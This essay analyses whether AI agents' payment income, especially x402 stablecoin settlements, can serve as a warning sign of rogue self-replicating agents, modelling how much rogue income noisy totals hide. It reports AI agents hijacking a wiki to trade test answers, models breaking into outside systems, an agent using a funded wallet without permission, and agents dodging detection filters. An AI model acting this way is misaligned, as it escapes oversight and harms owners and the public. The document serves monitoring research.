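# Telling rogue AI agents' income apart from legitimate AI agent commerce

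## Why the earnings of AI agents were taken as a warning sign

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out multi-step tasks by browsing websites, writing and running code, and calling other software services. Most agents work for a person or company that starts them, pays for their computing power and can switch them off. A *rogue agent* is an AI agent that keeps operating outside the control of any person or organisation, and the *rogue population* is all the rogue agents running at a given time, including copies they have made.

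Nobody can count rogue AI agents directly, but an observer can choose a *signpost* in advance, meaning a measurable quantity whose change would show that a threat is growing. The earnings of AI agents looked like a good one. A model costs money for every hour it runs, so an agent without a sponsor has to earn income or steal money, machines or access, and income tends to leave a record. As long as agents earned next to nothing, growth in their income would have been unusual enough to investigate.

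An AI agent's earnings are no longer a warning sign in themselves. People and companies now authorise agents to pay and collect money on their behalf, which is called *sanctioned agent commerce*. These payments are counted in the same totals as any that a rogue agent would make, so a rising total may only reflect growth in authorised payments.

### What a rogue agent would have to pay for

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, June 2026) profiles an escaped AI agent in the format that security analysts use for human attackers. It lists the agent's needs as computing power to run and copy the model, network access to outside services, storage for copies of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and money for cloud bills and model access. In the paper's hypothetical case, an agent inside an AI laboratory uses stolen credentials to copy its weights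 to outside servers. It then pays for more computing power from cryptocurrency accounts funded by rewards for reporting software bugs.

The signs they would watch for include billing anomalies and wallet activity that does not fit known human patterns. Income is not near the top of their list, and none of the twelve traces in their summary table is about earnings. They rate network traffic to the few companies that run frontier models as the most reliable structural detection point, and treat financial data as a complement to it. Outsiders usually cannot see all of that traffic, which is part of the reason to watch money instead.

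How much money an agent needs depends on what has to be copied to replicate it. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that small text files, totaling about 50 kilobytes, define an agent on OpenClaw, a popular framework for running agents, or on similar frameworks. Anyone who copies the files has copied the agent, as long as the copy can access a model. The model's weights stay with the company that sells access to them, so the agent has to pay each time it uses the model, unless it uses someone else's access key.

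An agent can also carry its own weights and run them on hijacked hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested this at the AI company Anthropic on cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, got itself running on 8 of the 9 hardware types they tried. Because the devices' owners would pay for the electricity, a population that spread this way could grow without earning any money, and a measure of earnings would miss it.

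### Four levels and a break-even condition

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, April 2026) gives the fullest account of an agent that covers its own costs. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that acquires and allocates the resources for its own operation without ongoing human participation, and it describes four levels on the way to such a system.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
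| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Tool-assisted | Uses tools and works through long tasks, on accounts and computing power that a sponsor supplies | The sponsor ends the process or revokes the credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Holds and spends its own funds, and earns enough to cover its costs | The host shuts down the machine or account it runs on, whatever its balance |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Rents new machines, sends them its keys, instructions and memory, and resumes there | Takedowns that outpace new copies |
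| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revises its own strategies, tools and code when platforms or markets change | No single company or authority |

Earnings matter most at the step from level 1 to level 2. Qu and colleagues put the threshold as an inequality, which in simpler symbols reads:

$$\text{expected revenue} \;\geq\; M + T + S + F + W$$

The left side is the agent's expected revenue over a period such as a week. The right side contains its costs over the same period: $M$ for inference (running the model), $T$ for outside tools and services, $S$ for rented computers and storage, $F$ for transaction fees, and $W$ for waste from failed attempts and retries.

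An agent that brings in $200 in an average week might spend $120 on inference, $15 on tools, $20 on a server, $1 on fees and $24 on retries, for a total of $180. It keeps $20. If it fails more often and retries cost $48, its total costs rise to $204 and it loses $4 a week on the same income. Margins this thin make the retry term important. They are also why the condition is about expected revenue, since an agent that breaks even on average still needs a reserve to get through a bad week.

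The $200 figure comes from a developer's report, cited by Qu and colleagues, of an agent that wrote and published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about that much within a week. They don't give the agent's costs, so it is unclear whether it broke even. For comparison, they cite a system that costs roughly a dollar an hour to run under certain configurations, or about $168 for a week of continuous use.

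At Level 3, the agent's lineage survives if new copies come online faster than providers shut old ones down, for example five a week against four. Copies cost money, so an agent that earns a surplus can increase its numbers by spending it on more copies.

A self-funding agent can be legitimate. For example, a company's sales agent that earns more than it costs meets the break-even condition, but the company can still switch it off. Qu and colleagues expect early self-funding agents to share a wallet with their developer or hand over part of their surplus, because that gives the developer a reason to build them. Covering its costs is close to necessary for a rogue agent that rents its computing power, but far from sufficient to identify one.

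### How an agent pays, and what the payment leaves behind

A bank account normally belongs to a person or company whose identity the bank has checked. In its tests of whether models could replicate themselves, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats access to traditional finance as a separate hurdle. A blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly, doesn't require this identity check. A *wallet* is an address on the blockchain, and any person or software with its secret key can move its funds. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), the features of cryptocurrencies that matter for AI include irreversible transfers and the ability to create accounts and transfer funds without registration or identification. Most wallets meant for everyday payments hold *stablecoins*, which are blockchain tokens meant to keep the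 value of a currency. The relevant stablecoin here is USDC, which is meant to keep the value of the US dollar.

The protocol *x402* lets software pay for a web request with a stablecoin transfer. Its name comes from a status code of the web, 402, which means "payment required". The version of the specification that PayAI, a payment service, publishes describes the exchange in four steps, and the later *x402 Specification v2* keeps them while allowing other channels than ordinary web traffic. With the settlement stage spelled out, a payment goes like this:

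1. The client, which may be an agent, asks a server for something, such as a data lookup.
2. The request carries no payment, so the server answers with code 402 and its terms: the price and the ways to pay it.
3. The client's wallet signs an authorisation and the client repeats the request with the authorisation attached. It names the paying address, the receiving address, the amount, the times between which it is valid and a one-off number that prevents a second use.
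4. The server checks the authorisation, by itself or through a *facilitator*. Circle, the company that issues USDC, describes a facilitator as an optional service that verifies and settles payments for sellers, who then need not deal with the blockchain. As Fireblocks' *x402 protocol reference* makes clear, this check moves no money.
5. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain, and the token's own program moves the amount from payer to seller. One completed payment on the ledger is a *settlement*. The client gets its data.

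The worked example in the documentation for Avalanche, a blockchain, is a payment of one cent, written as 10,000 because USDC amounts are given in millionths of a dollar. The authorisation is valid for 65 seconds.

The authorisation for an x402 payment contains two addresses, an amount, some times and a serial number, but no field for what kind of thing signed it. Spark's *x402*, a vendor's guide, presents it as an advantage that any wallet can sign. A ten-line script that buys the same weather report every minute, a person who presses a button and an agent that reasoned its way to the purchase all leave the same record. An agent whose owner reads a spending report every week also leaves the same record as an agent with no owner. Published figures for "agent payments" over x402 therefore count payments over a protocol that agents can use, whether or not agents made them.

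Companies with large legitimate businesses back the x402 protocol. According to Spark, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare founded the x402 Foundation in September 2025, and the Linux Foundation adopted the protocol in April 2026 with 22 founding members, including Visa, Mastercard and Google. These firms are working to increase x402 traffic.

Card payments have the opposite problem. The bank and the card network know whose card it is, often down to a passport number, but they do not publish individual payments. Outside researchers can see every settlement on a public blockchain, though not who is behind it, but they cannot see an agent booking flights with its owner's credit card. Their measures will therefore rely heavily on blockchain data, even though Allen and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the technology, concede that it lacks significant traction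 in payments. The blog agent's $200 came through a publishing platform, and such income may never appear on a public blockchain.

### What had happened by late 2026

A few agents have made money in public. Qu and colleagues mention Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun, an environment in which agents with wallets reproduce and compete. Most such projects have a single source of income, typically the sale of joke cryptocurrencies, and a change in platform rules can end it. As of April 2026, Qu and colleagues found limited evidence that agents could support themselves over long periods, and reported that there were no fully self-sovereign agents.

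Part of its case is out of date because it relies on the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects on which leading agents completed about 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. Models have improved a great deal since then. Costs are falling too. Bollinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent built an iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000, with one unnecessary human intervention. Partway through, the agent reorganised its work, unprompted, so that it cost a tenth as much to run. Both changes make it easier for agents to break even, though a published app is still some way from a profitable business.

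The record of agents acting outside control is longer, and most of it is recent. Bollinger and colleagues wrote on 23 June 2026 that there was no confirmed real-world incident they could test their methods on. Their standard was demanding, close to that of the *International AI Safety Report*, which describes systems outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". For lesser events, they cite the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which counted 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026 in over 183,000 publicly shared transcripts.

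While that paper was coming out, agents were already editing an abandoned German programming wiki. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports more than 15,000 edits between May and June, which nobody noticed until late August. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that the agents, which the researchers attributed to OpenAI, used the site as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. Within days, volunteers believed they had traced similar activity to at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class. Much of that has not been independently confirmed, and for most of the new sites nobody has established whose agents they were. When Axios wrote, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) reports that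 OpenAI also admitted its incident reporting needs to improve.

Common Dreams reports that three of Anthropic's models got into the systems of three outside organisations during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the test environment had a live connection. In its September assessment, Anthropic could not name a single root cause and conceded that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. If a developer's own tests can miss such behaviour, there is a decent argument for outside monitoring as well.

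The agents in the two best-known episodes of 2026 probably do not count as rogue under the definition above. They did things their developers had not sanctioned, some of them for weeks, but they did so during tests, on computing power that somebody else was presumably paying for and could withdraw. As reported, neither episode centred on money, so neither would have changed the earnings measure.

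Anthropic had not yet found a fully runaway program that copies itself, according to *Anthropic报告* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, but one may not be far off. Zhou and Freeman found in October that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and stronger models could already copy themselves from end to end in a simplified test. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. At their past rate of improvement, these small models would catch up by the end of 2026. Such replicators would probably spread slowly, with their population taking days to double. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

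### What a rising total would prove

If the total income of wallets thought to belong to agents doubles in a month, a large retailer may have let its customers' agents pay by stablecoin. Developers may have moved some old scripts onto x402, an operator may be sending money among its own wallets to look busy, or a rogue population may have doubled. The settlements look alike in every case, so the total is no more evidence of rogue growth than of the other explanations. The first explanation is also more likely than it was in 2025, because so many firms are promoting agent payments.

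A flat total for AI agents' blockchain income is little reassurance, because rogue agents could run on hijacked computers or take card payments, and neither would show up in the total. A small total does limit how many rogue agents can live on blockchain income, since together they can't earn more than all agents earn there, and each has costs to cover. Every legitimate payment raises that limit. How useful the total still is as a warning sign depends on how high it is now and how large rogue income would have to be to stand out from ordinary fluctuations in legitimate income.

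## Calculate how much rogue income the total can hide

A total hides rogue income for as long as the ordinary ups and downs of legitimate income are larger. To put a number on that, suppose an observer can see the combined monthly income of all wallets that seem to belong to AI agents, but cannot tell the wallets apart. The total $T$ is a sum:

$$T = L + R$$

$R$ is the income of rogue agents. $L$ is legitimate income, which here covers everything else, including *manufactured activity* (payments an operator makes among its own wallets that serve no outside demand).

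### How fast a mixed total grows

If legitimate income grows at a monthly rate $g_L$ and rogue income at a rate $g_R$, next month's total is $L(1+g_L) + R(1+g_R)$. Subtracting this month's total and dividing by it gives the growth rate of the total:

$$g_T = \frac{L}{T}\,g_L + \frac{R}{T}\,g_R = g_L + \frac{R}{T}\,(g_R - g_L)$$

The growth rate of total income is the average of the rogue and legitimate growth rates, weighted by each group's share of income. A small rogue share therefore has very little effect on it. If rogue agents earn 1% of the income and their income grows 16 percentage points faster than legitimate income, the total grows only 0.16 points faster than legitimate income.

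Nobody would notice 0.16 points, because legitimate income doesn't grow smoothly. Let $f$ be its ordinary fluctuation, meaning the fraction by which a normal month lands above or below the trend. Rogue income stands out only when

$$R > f L$$

Below that level, a rogue population's income looks the same in the total as a good month for legitimate commerce. The condition makes detection look easier than it is, because it assumes the observer knows the trend in legitimate income. In practice, the observer has to estimate that trend from past totals, which already include rogue income, and so would mistake some rogue growth for legitimate growth.

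### An example with invented figures

In this example, legitimate income starts at $5 million a month, grows 10% a month and fluctuates by 20%. Rogue income starts at $50,000 a month and doubles every three months, growing about 26% a month.

The rogue figures have to be invented. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still listed full escape as hypothetical in October, so there is no known rogue income to measure. The $5 million figure is the right order of magnitude. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured x402 payments on Base, the blockchain that carries most of them. The total works out at about $4.8 million a month, although more than half of that was provably circular payments.

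| Month | Legitimate income | Ordinary fluctuation | Rogue income | Rogue income relative to legitimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $5.0 million | $1.0 million | $0.05 million | 1.0% |
| 6 | $8.9 million | $1.8 million | $0.2 million | 2.3% |
| 12 | $15.7 million | $3.1 million | $0.8 million | 5.1% |
| 18 | $27.8 million | $5.6 million | $3.2 million | 11.5% |
| 22 | $40.7 million | $8.1 million | $8.1 million | 19.8% |
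| 24 | $49.2 million | $9.8 million | $12.8 million | 26.0% |

Rogue income stays within the fluctuation in the total for about 22 months, growing about 160-fold in that time, from $50,000 to $8.1 million a month. At the dollar an hour that Qu and colleagues cite for one cheap system, $50,000 a month would keep about 70 agents running around the clock, and $8.1 million would keep about 11,000 running.

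An observer who looked only at monthly growth rates would do even worse. The total grows by 10.16% in the first month and by about 12.6% in month 22. Even if rogue agents earned all of the income, the total would grow by 26% a month, which is 16 points above the legitimate rate. A 20% fluctuation is enough to hide that difference, so the observer has to compare the level of the total with a forecast.

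The waiting time for other figures follows from the same condition. If $r_0$ is the ratio of rogue to legitimate income at the start, the number of months until rogue income stands out is

$$t = \frac{\ln(f/r_0)}{\ln(1+g_R) - \ln(1+g_L)}$$

In the example this is 3.00 divided by 0.136, or 22 months. Halving the starting rogue income adds only five months, because the starting size is inside the logarithm in the numerator. The gap between the growth rates, which is the denominator, matters more. *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional forecast scenario, has about 100,000 rogue agents in November 2026 and about a million in early 2027. If that increase takes five months, the population doubles every month and a half. Income growing that fast would stand out after about eight months, when it had grown about 44-fold.

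If legitimate income also doubles every three months, the denominator is zero and rogue income never becomes noticeable in the total, because it stays at 1% of legitimate income. If legitimate income grows faster, rogue income shrinks as a share of the total while the rogue population keeps doubling.

### Whether 20% is a fair allowance

Actual swings have been much larger than 20%. In Ling and colleagues' data, monthly x402 settlements on Base fell from 64 million in November 2025 to 43 million in December and about 12 million in January. The sharpest jump came from three wallets that started paying themselves in mid-November and stopped two weeks later, within two seconds of one another. These figures count payments, while the model uses dollars, but dollar amounts swing too. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain intelligence company TRM Labs, estimates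 that agents moved roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month over x402 during 2026.

With a fluctuation of 50%, rogue income in the example would stay hidden for 29 months and grow almost 800-fold.

Averaging over several months helps somewhat. If monthly fluctuations were independent, a twelve-month average would shrink a 20% fluctuation to just under 6%, and the observer would notice the rogue income after about 18 months instead of 22. But one operator's campaign can lift the total for weeks or months, so the fluctuations are not independent and averaging would help less.

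### Cryptocurrency crime as a precedent

Something similar happened with crime in 2021, when criminal transactions rose 79%, to about $14 billion, according to figures from the blockchain research company Chainalysis reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Total transaction volume rose 567%, to $15.8 trillion, so the additional crime made up roughly one dollar in every 2,000 of the total's growth. Crime's share of transactions fell from 0.62% to 0.15%, according to *Crypto crime just hit an all-time high of $14 billion* (Vanian, 2022).

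The same thing happened less dramatically in 2025, when the value that illicit wallets received rose by nearly 145%, to $158 billion, while its share of overall volume fell from 1.3% to 1.2%, according to TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026). TRM Labs calls total blockchain volume a "noisy denominator", because high-frequency trading and funds that cycle through the same addresses inflate it.

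The total would not have shown in either year that crime was growing. Analysts knew because they had linked particular wallets to criminals and added up what those wallets received. No such list of wallets exists for rogue agents, so an observer would need a rule for picking out wallets that might belong to them.

### What a filter changes

We call any such rule a filter. The *capture rate* is the share of rogue income that the filter keeps, and the *leak rate* is the share of all other income that it wrongly keeps.

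Suppose a filter has a capture rate of 60% and a leak rate of 0.5%. With the figures from the start of the example, it keeps $30,000 of the $50,000 in rogue income and $25,000 of the $5 million in other income. Filtering therefore raises rogue income from 1% of other income to 120% of it.

With $c$ for the capture rate and $\ell$ for the leak rate, the ratio after filtering is

$$\frac{cR}{\ell L} = \frac{c}{\ell} \times \frac{R}{L}$$

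The filter multiplies the ratio by $c/\ell$, which is 120 here. If both rates stay constant, so does that factor. From one month to the next, the ratio changes by

$$\frac{cR(1+g_R)}{\ell L(1+g_L)} \div \frac{cR}{\ell L} = \frac{1+g_R}{1+g_L}$$

The capture and leak rates have cancelled out. The filter improves the starting position once and leaves relative growth exactly as it was.

The filter can produce a large one-off gain. With $5 million of legitimate income, it cuts the most rogue income the total can hide from $1 million a month to about $8,300, roughly what eleven agents would earn at a dollar an hour.

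But the gain runs out if legitimate commerce grows faster than the rogue population. If the example's growth rates were swapped, legitimate income would double every three months while rogue income grew 10% a month, and rogue income would never stand out without a filter. With a filter, it would stand out at first. After about 13 months, it would fall back inside the 20% fluctuation despite having grown about 3.5-fold, and the observer would need a better filter.

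A good filter has to keep out other money as well as capture rogue income. One that captured 90% of rogue income but let through 5% of the rest would keep $45,000 of rogue income and $250,000 of other money, and the rogue part would still be within a 20% fluctuation. A stricter filter that captured only 10% and let through 0.01% would keep $5,000 and $500. That ratio is far better, but sums this small depend on a handful of wallets, so they can swing by much more than 20%. Ling and colleagues found that in June 2026 a single pair of wallets added almost 400,000 settlements a day to the x402 count. If one such pair gets through a strict filter, it can outweigh everything else the filter keeps.

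Hodge ran into this trade-off when trying to separate agents from ordinary scripts, a different task from separating rogue agents from sanctioned ones but with the same difficulty. After screening out suspicious flows, Hodge applied a permissive test that kept payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. A strict test also required that the pattern last for months, and that the payer either appear in a public registry of agents or have paid more than one seller. The permissive test kept 7.5% of the screened payments and the strict one kept 0.6%.

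Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. A rogue agent that started last week and buys only model access would fail the strict test, while a script whose purchases vary in price would pass the permissive one.

An observer can estimate the leak rate of a filter aimed at rogue income by running it on wallets whose owners are known. The capture rate is harder to estimate because there are no confirmed rogue wallets to test the filter on.

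### A filter that drifts

The result above depends on constant rates, and a small change in the leak rate can change the filtered total a lot. If the leak rate rises from 0.5% to 1% while everyone's income stays the same, leaked income doubles from $25,000 to $50,000, and the filtered total rises from $55,000 to $80,000. The leak rate could rise if the filter discards wallets with a known corporate owner and companies start giving their agents new, unlabelled ones.

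An observer who still assumes 0.5% will attribute the extra $25,000 to rogue agents. After dividing it by the 60% capture rate, they will estimate about $42,000 of new rogue income on top of the original $50,000. This false increase looks like almost three months of growth in the example.

A falling capture rate can hide growth in rogue income. If rogue income doubles to $100,000 while the capture rate falls from 60% to 30%, the filter keeps $30,000 both before and after. Agents that learn what the filter detects could lower the capture rate on purpose.

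Crime statistics have the same problem. TRM Labs attributes part of the 2025 increase to new sanctions and to better identification of wallets belonging to people and companies already under sanctions. In *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*, Chainalysis reported a lower illicit total for 2024 than for 2023, but suspected that the 2024 figure would end up higher as identification improved. An apparent fall in crime can therefore become a rise even if no new crimes occur. Anyone who changes a filter should rerun the new version on earlier months before comparing them with the present. This corrects for changes to the filter, but not for changes in how companies or rogue agents behave.

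### If rogue income is mostly criminal

The model assumes that rogue income is part of the total, but much of it may not be. Ling and colleagues count a transfer as an x402 payment only if it uses a signed authorisation and comes through one of 30 known facilitators. A ransom, or the contents of a stolen wallet, would normally arrive as an ordinary transfer, which their count leaves out. If rogue agents live by fraud and theft, total agent commerce was a poor indicator of their income even when it was tiny, and its growth made it only a little less useful.

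There are reasons to expect rogue agents to turn to crime. Honest selling over x402 has paid almost nothing. Among the 624 sellers in the main catalogue that ever received a payment on Base, median lifetime revenue was $3.96. TRM Labs, in *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record*, estimates that about $35 billion went to fraud schemes in 2025 and that hackers stole another $2.87 billion. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to sustain its revenue may discover that illicit work pays substantially better, even if its developer never intended this. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline* scenario, 70% of rogue agents concentrate on making money, "through both legal and illegal means".

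In one minor real case, an AI model also took the funds it needed instead of earning them. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, describes an internal OpenAI model that needed to pay fees on a test network while working on a trading app. It failed to get free tokens, so it used a funded wallet without permission. The tokens had little real value, and the model was trying to finish its assigned task, not to support itself.

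In the example, if only a tenth of rogue income passes through the channels that the total covers, the visible part starts at $5,000 a month and takes 39 months to stand out instead of 22. By then, rogue income has grown about 8,000-fold. If agents turn to crime as they become more capable, the visible part could even shrink while the population grows.

I think this objection is largely right about agent-commerce totals, but it doesn't give us a better total to watch. Adding criminal income would dilute rogue income even more. Fraud schemes took in almost $3 billion a month in 2025, and $50,000 is less than one part in 50,000 of that. Theft is also very uneven. One attack, on the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, accounted for 51% of that year's hacking losses.

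Not all rogue agents would be criminals, either. An agent could keep running without anyone's permission and still earn its money honestly. Qu and colleagues expect that training a model to respect legal and ethical limits would make it less likely to choose illicit work, though they don't consider this a complete safeguard.

If stolen cryptocurrency goes to a wallet on a public blockchain, a measure of everything that wallet receives will include it, whichever protocol carried the payment. The possibility of crime is therefore a reason to measure the income of particular wallets instead of the volume of a payment protocol. This would still miss fraud paid into bank accounts and agents that run on stolen computing power.

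### If a larger market gives rogue agents more work

The model also treats legitimate and rogue income as separate, each with its own growth rate, but they may well be connected. A rogue agent can sell data or code to the same customers as a sanctioned one, and more customers pay by stablecoin when agent commerce grows. If they are connected, a rising total is evidence that more rogue agents can earn enough to keep running.

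Market growth does show that there is more room for rogue agents, up to a point. But if rogue income grows at the same rate as the market, it never stands out. Suppose rogue income always equals 1% of legitimate income. If legitimate income rises from $5 million to $50 million, rogue income rises from $50,000 to $500,000. But an observer can only infer that increase by already knowing the 1%, and the total would look almost the same if there were no rogue income.

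More payments don't necessarily mean more work for a newcomer. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports that payments on Base had passed 138 million by October, yet few sellers have earned much. Ling and colleagues found over 25,000 services advertised for payment on Base, but these shared only 811 receiving addresses, of which 249 had ever earned $10. Legitimate agents compete for the same jobs, and their owners can run them at a loss for a while, which a rogue agent without savings cannot do. Qu and colleagues expect self-funding agents to push down pay for standardised digital tasks.

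They also point out that an agent can survive without a broad market, either on one narrow kind of task that pays well enough or on occasional profitable periods. A figure for the whole market doesn't show whether such niches exist or who is earning in them, which is what matters for a rogue population.

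## Measure what today's agent payments consist of

Most x402 payments so far have probably not been purchases by AI agents. On Base, about 85% of them went from a wallet to itself or between wallets that showed signs of having the same operator, and much of the rest appears to come from ordinary scripts. Anyone searching these payments for rogue income needs to know which kinds are safe to discard and which could involve rogue agents.

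### Finding the payments and the payers

Ling and colleagues made the most detailed count. They counted 136,708,672 settlements worth $44,121,383.81 on Base over the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026.

The blockchain doesn't record which transfers are x402 payments, because the web request being paid for happens elsewhere. This is why the count uses both conditions mentioned earlier, a signed authorisation and a known facilitator. Using either one alone gives a misleading total. Including signed authorisations from all sources adds only 3% to the number of payments but raises their value to $772 million, because other businesses use the same kind of transfer for much larger sums. Counting every USDC transfer sent by addresses that ever submitted such an authorisation gives $42.3 billion, because some of those addresses also move money for company treasuries and trading.

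The facilitator submits each payment, so its address appears on the ledger as the sender. Counting senders would therefore mistake 129 facilitator addresses for customers. Ling and colleagues instead identified the payer by the address that signed the authorisation, and checked that the money had left that address. They counted 491,587 payers and 116,781 recipients.

One operator can own hundreds of those wallets. Ling and colleagues grouped wallets that got their money from the same dedicated funder, often in identical amounts, or whose addresses ended in the same improbable string of characters. They did not count exchanges or bridges (services that move tokens between blockchains) as shared funders, because these fund many unrelated wallets. Grouping reduced the number of payers needed to account for half of all payments from 112 to three.

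They also counted 49.5 million settlements worth $9.0 million on Solana, another blockchain. Solana has no equivalent of the authorisation record, so that count is looser and they kept it separate.

### What the payments were

Investigators of fake trading on exchanges look for automation, identical amounts and wallets with a common funder. These signs don't work well for AI agents, because a legitimate agent is also automated, may pay one cent for the same data lookup thousands of times, and may be one of many agents its owner funds from one treasury. Ling and colleagues therefore relied mainly on whether money reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets, and sorted every settlement into three tiers.

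| Tier | Which payments belong to it | Share of payments | Share of value | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or the payment stays in a group that no money leaves | 21.20% | 54.08% | $23.9 million |
| Internal settlement | Payer and recipient are in the same group, but some money leaves the group | 63.78% | 16.82% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside the payer's group, or the payer has no known group | 15.02% | 29.09% | $12.8 million |

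Almost all of the fictitious payments are self-payments, in which a wallet pays itself. The three wallets behind the November 2025 jump made 27.1 million of the 27.5 million self-payments. The remaining fictitious payments were made within four closed groups of wallets. The receiving wallets in these groups moved $779,488.96, none of which left the groups.

A self-payment can be legitimate. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* describes wallets that send money to themselves as a test before they buy anything. But 27 million self-payments are far more than testing would require.

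The largest group in the internal tier centers on a payment service called lnpay. A funder put in $10,000 and gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. Those wallets then made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's receiving wallet, which took in $415,765 and sent 98.34% of it back to the funder. Because the remaining $6,917 left the group, Ling and colleagues classed the payments as internal rather than fictitious. The second-largest group made 29.5 million payments, 0.9% of which went outside the group, and 70% of its payers made their first payment on the same day.

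Internal settlement can reflect real purchases. For example, a company that manages wallets for its customers may use the blockchain to record what they buy. Ling and colleagues argue that such payments are not evidence of trade between independent parties, but they make no claim about any operator's intentions or its business outside the blockchain. Even if every group classed as internal on a single piece of evidence turned out to be independent, the fictitious and internal tiers would still make up 72% of payments.

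Operators have a reason to manufacture payments, since public indexes rank x402 services by the number of payments they complete and some tokens are marketed on payment volume. Manufacturing payments costs operators very little because facilitators pay the blockchain's fees, which Ling and colleagues estimate at about $356,000 for all 136.7 million settlements, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. On 1 January 2026, the largest facilitator started charging per settlement, and the number of payments began its largest sustained fall that day. Several operators wound down in the same month, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the charge caused.

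### Why the range for independent demand is so wide

Ling and colleagues put genuinely independent demand somewhere between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper bound is more than 100 times the lower one.

The upper bound includes everything they could not prove fictitious, which means all of the internal and unattributed tiers. The lower bound includes only unattributed payments to sellers listed in the main public catalogue of x402 services, which Coinbase runs. Two sums of money account for the gap:

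- $7.4 million of internal settlement, which may or may not have real customers behind it.
- $12.6 million of unattributed payments to recipients that are not in the catalogue. These may be private services, or they may be further wallets of an operator whose connection to the payer left no trace that the grouping rules could pick up.

More blockchain data would not settle either question, because the ledger does not record whether anyone delivered a service. The lower bound is also uncertain, because a seller in the catalogue could be buying from itself through wallets that Ling and colleagues did not link to it.

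They made one attempt to classify the unattributed tier. Seven people read behavioural summaries for a sample of 500 payers and labelled each payer as independent, manufactured or ambiguous. Models trained on the 438 clear cases classed 88% of the 457,400 unattributed payers as manufactured. That figure deserves little weight, because the models got about 80% of the labelled cases right, after adjusting for the size of each class, and the labels themselves may reflect what people expect a fake customer to look like.

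The number of rogue agents a warning measure could miss depends heavily on where the true figure falls in this range. Over 30 days, the two bounds come to about $20,000 and $2.2 million. The 20% fluctuation assumed in the earlier example could hide the income of about six rogue agents at the lower bound and about 600 at the upper bound, if each earns a dollar an hour.

### How much of it looks like agents

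Hodge's attempt to separate agents from scripts started with $52.7 million in 198.9 million settlements on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. Three screens then removed:

1. addresses that paid themselves
2. bulk flows from one or two payers
3. sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers.

This left $25.62 million. Of that, 7.5% (about $1.9 million) looks agentic under the permissive test described earlier, and 0.6% (about $154,000) under the strict one. The strict figure averages just under $10,000 a month over 16 months, which fits Hodge's separate monthly estimate for 2026.

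The share that survived Hodge's screens, 49%, is close to the 46% of value that Ling and colleagues could not prove fictitious. The two methods remove different things, so the match is less reassuring than it looks. A hub paid by a group of 337 wallets could pass Hodge's third screen because it has far more than ten buyers. A real service with six customers would fail that screen but pass Ling and colleagues' sorting.

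Hodge's agent tests rely heavily on the assumption that an agent buys various things at various prices while a script keeps paying the same price. Hodge concedes that many agents may do a single job and buy repeatedly from one service, and the tests would undercount these agents. The tests could also mistake a script for an agent. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) found a wallet on Base that had paid one recipient about three times a second for 52 days, at 183,820 different prices. Price variation alone would make the wallet look like an agent, but a program that charges by request size would produce the same record.

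Purchases have also changed several times. According to Hodge, they were mostly speculative in late 2025, though there was also a burst of payments to one AI analysis service. A single payment contract dominated the first half of 2026, and AI services returned mid-year through one payment router. Much of the early surge came from PING, a joke cryptocurrency that people could create only by making small x402 payments. A baseline from any one of these periods would have predicted the next period's purchases poorly.

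### Why published totals disagree

Companies publish very different totals for what they all call agent payments. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares three figures for the same 30 days in early 2026. The protocol's own website gave $24 million. Data from Allium, a blockchain data company, showed about $3 million. The analytics company Artemis then removed wallets that paid themselves or passed money in circles, which left $1.6 million.

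Using Artemis data for a longer period, Visa reported $15.0 million in 109.6 million payments up to 21 April 2026, excluding identified fake trading and tests. Its summary gives the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but dividing the totals gives about 14 cents. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports a higher total from a Visa and Artemis analysis, with about 90% of the spending coming from roughly 4,000 wallets.

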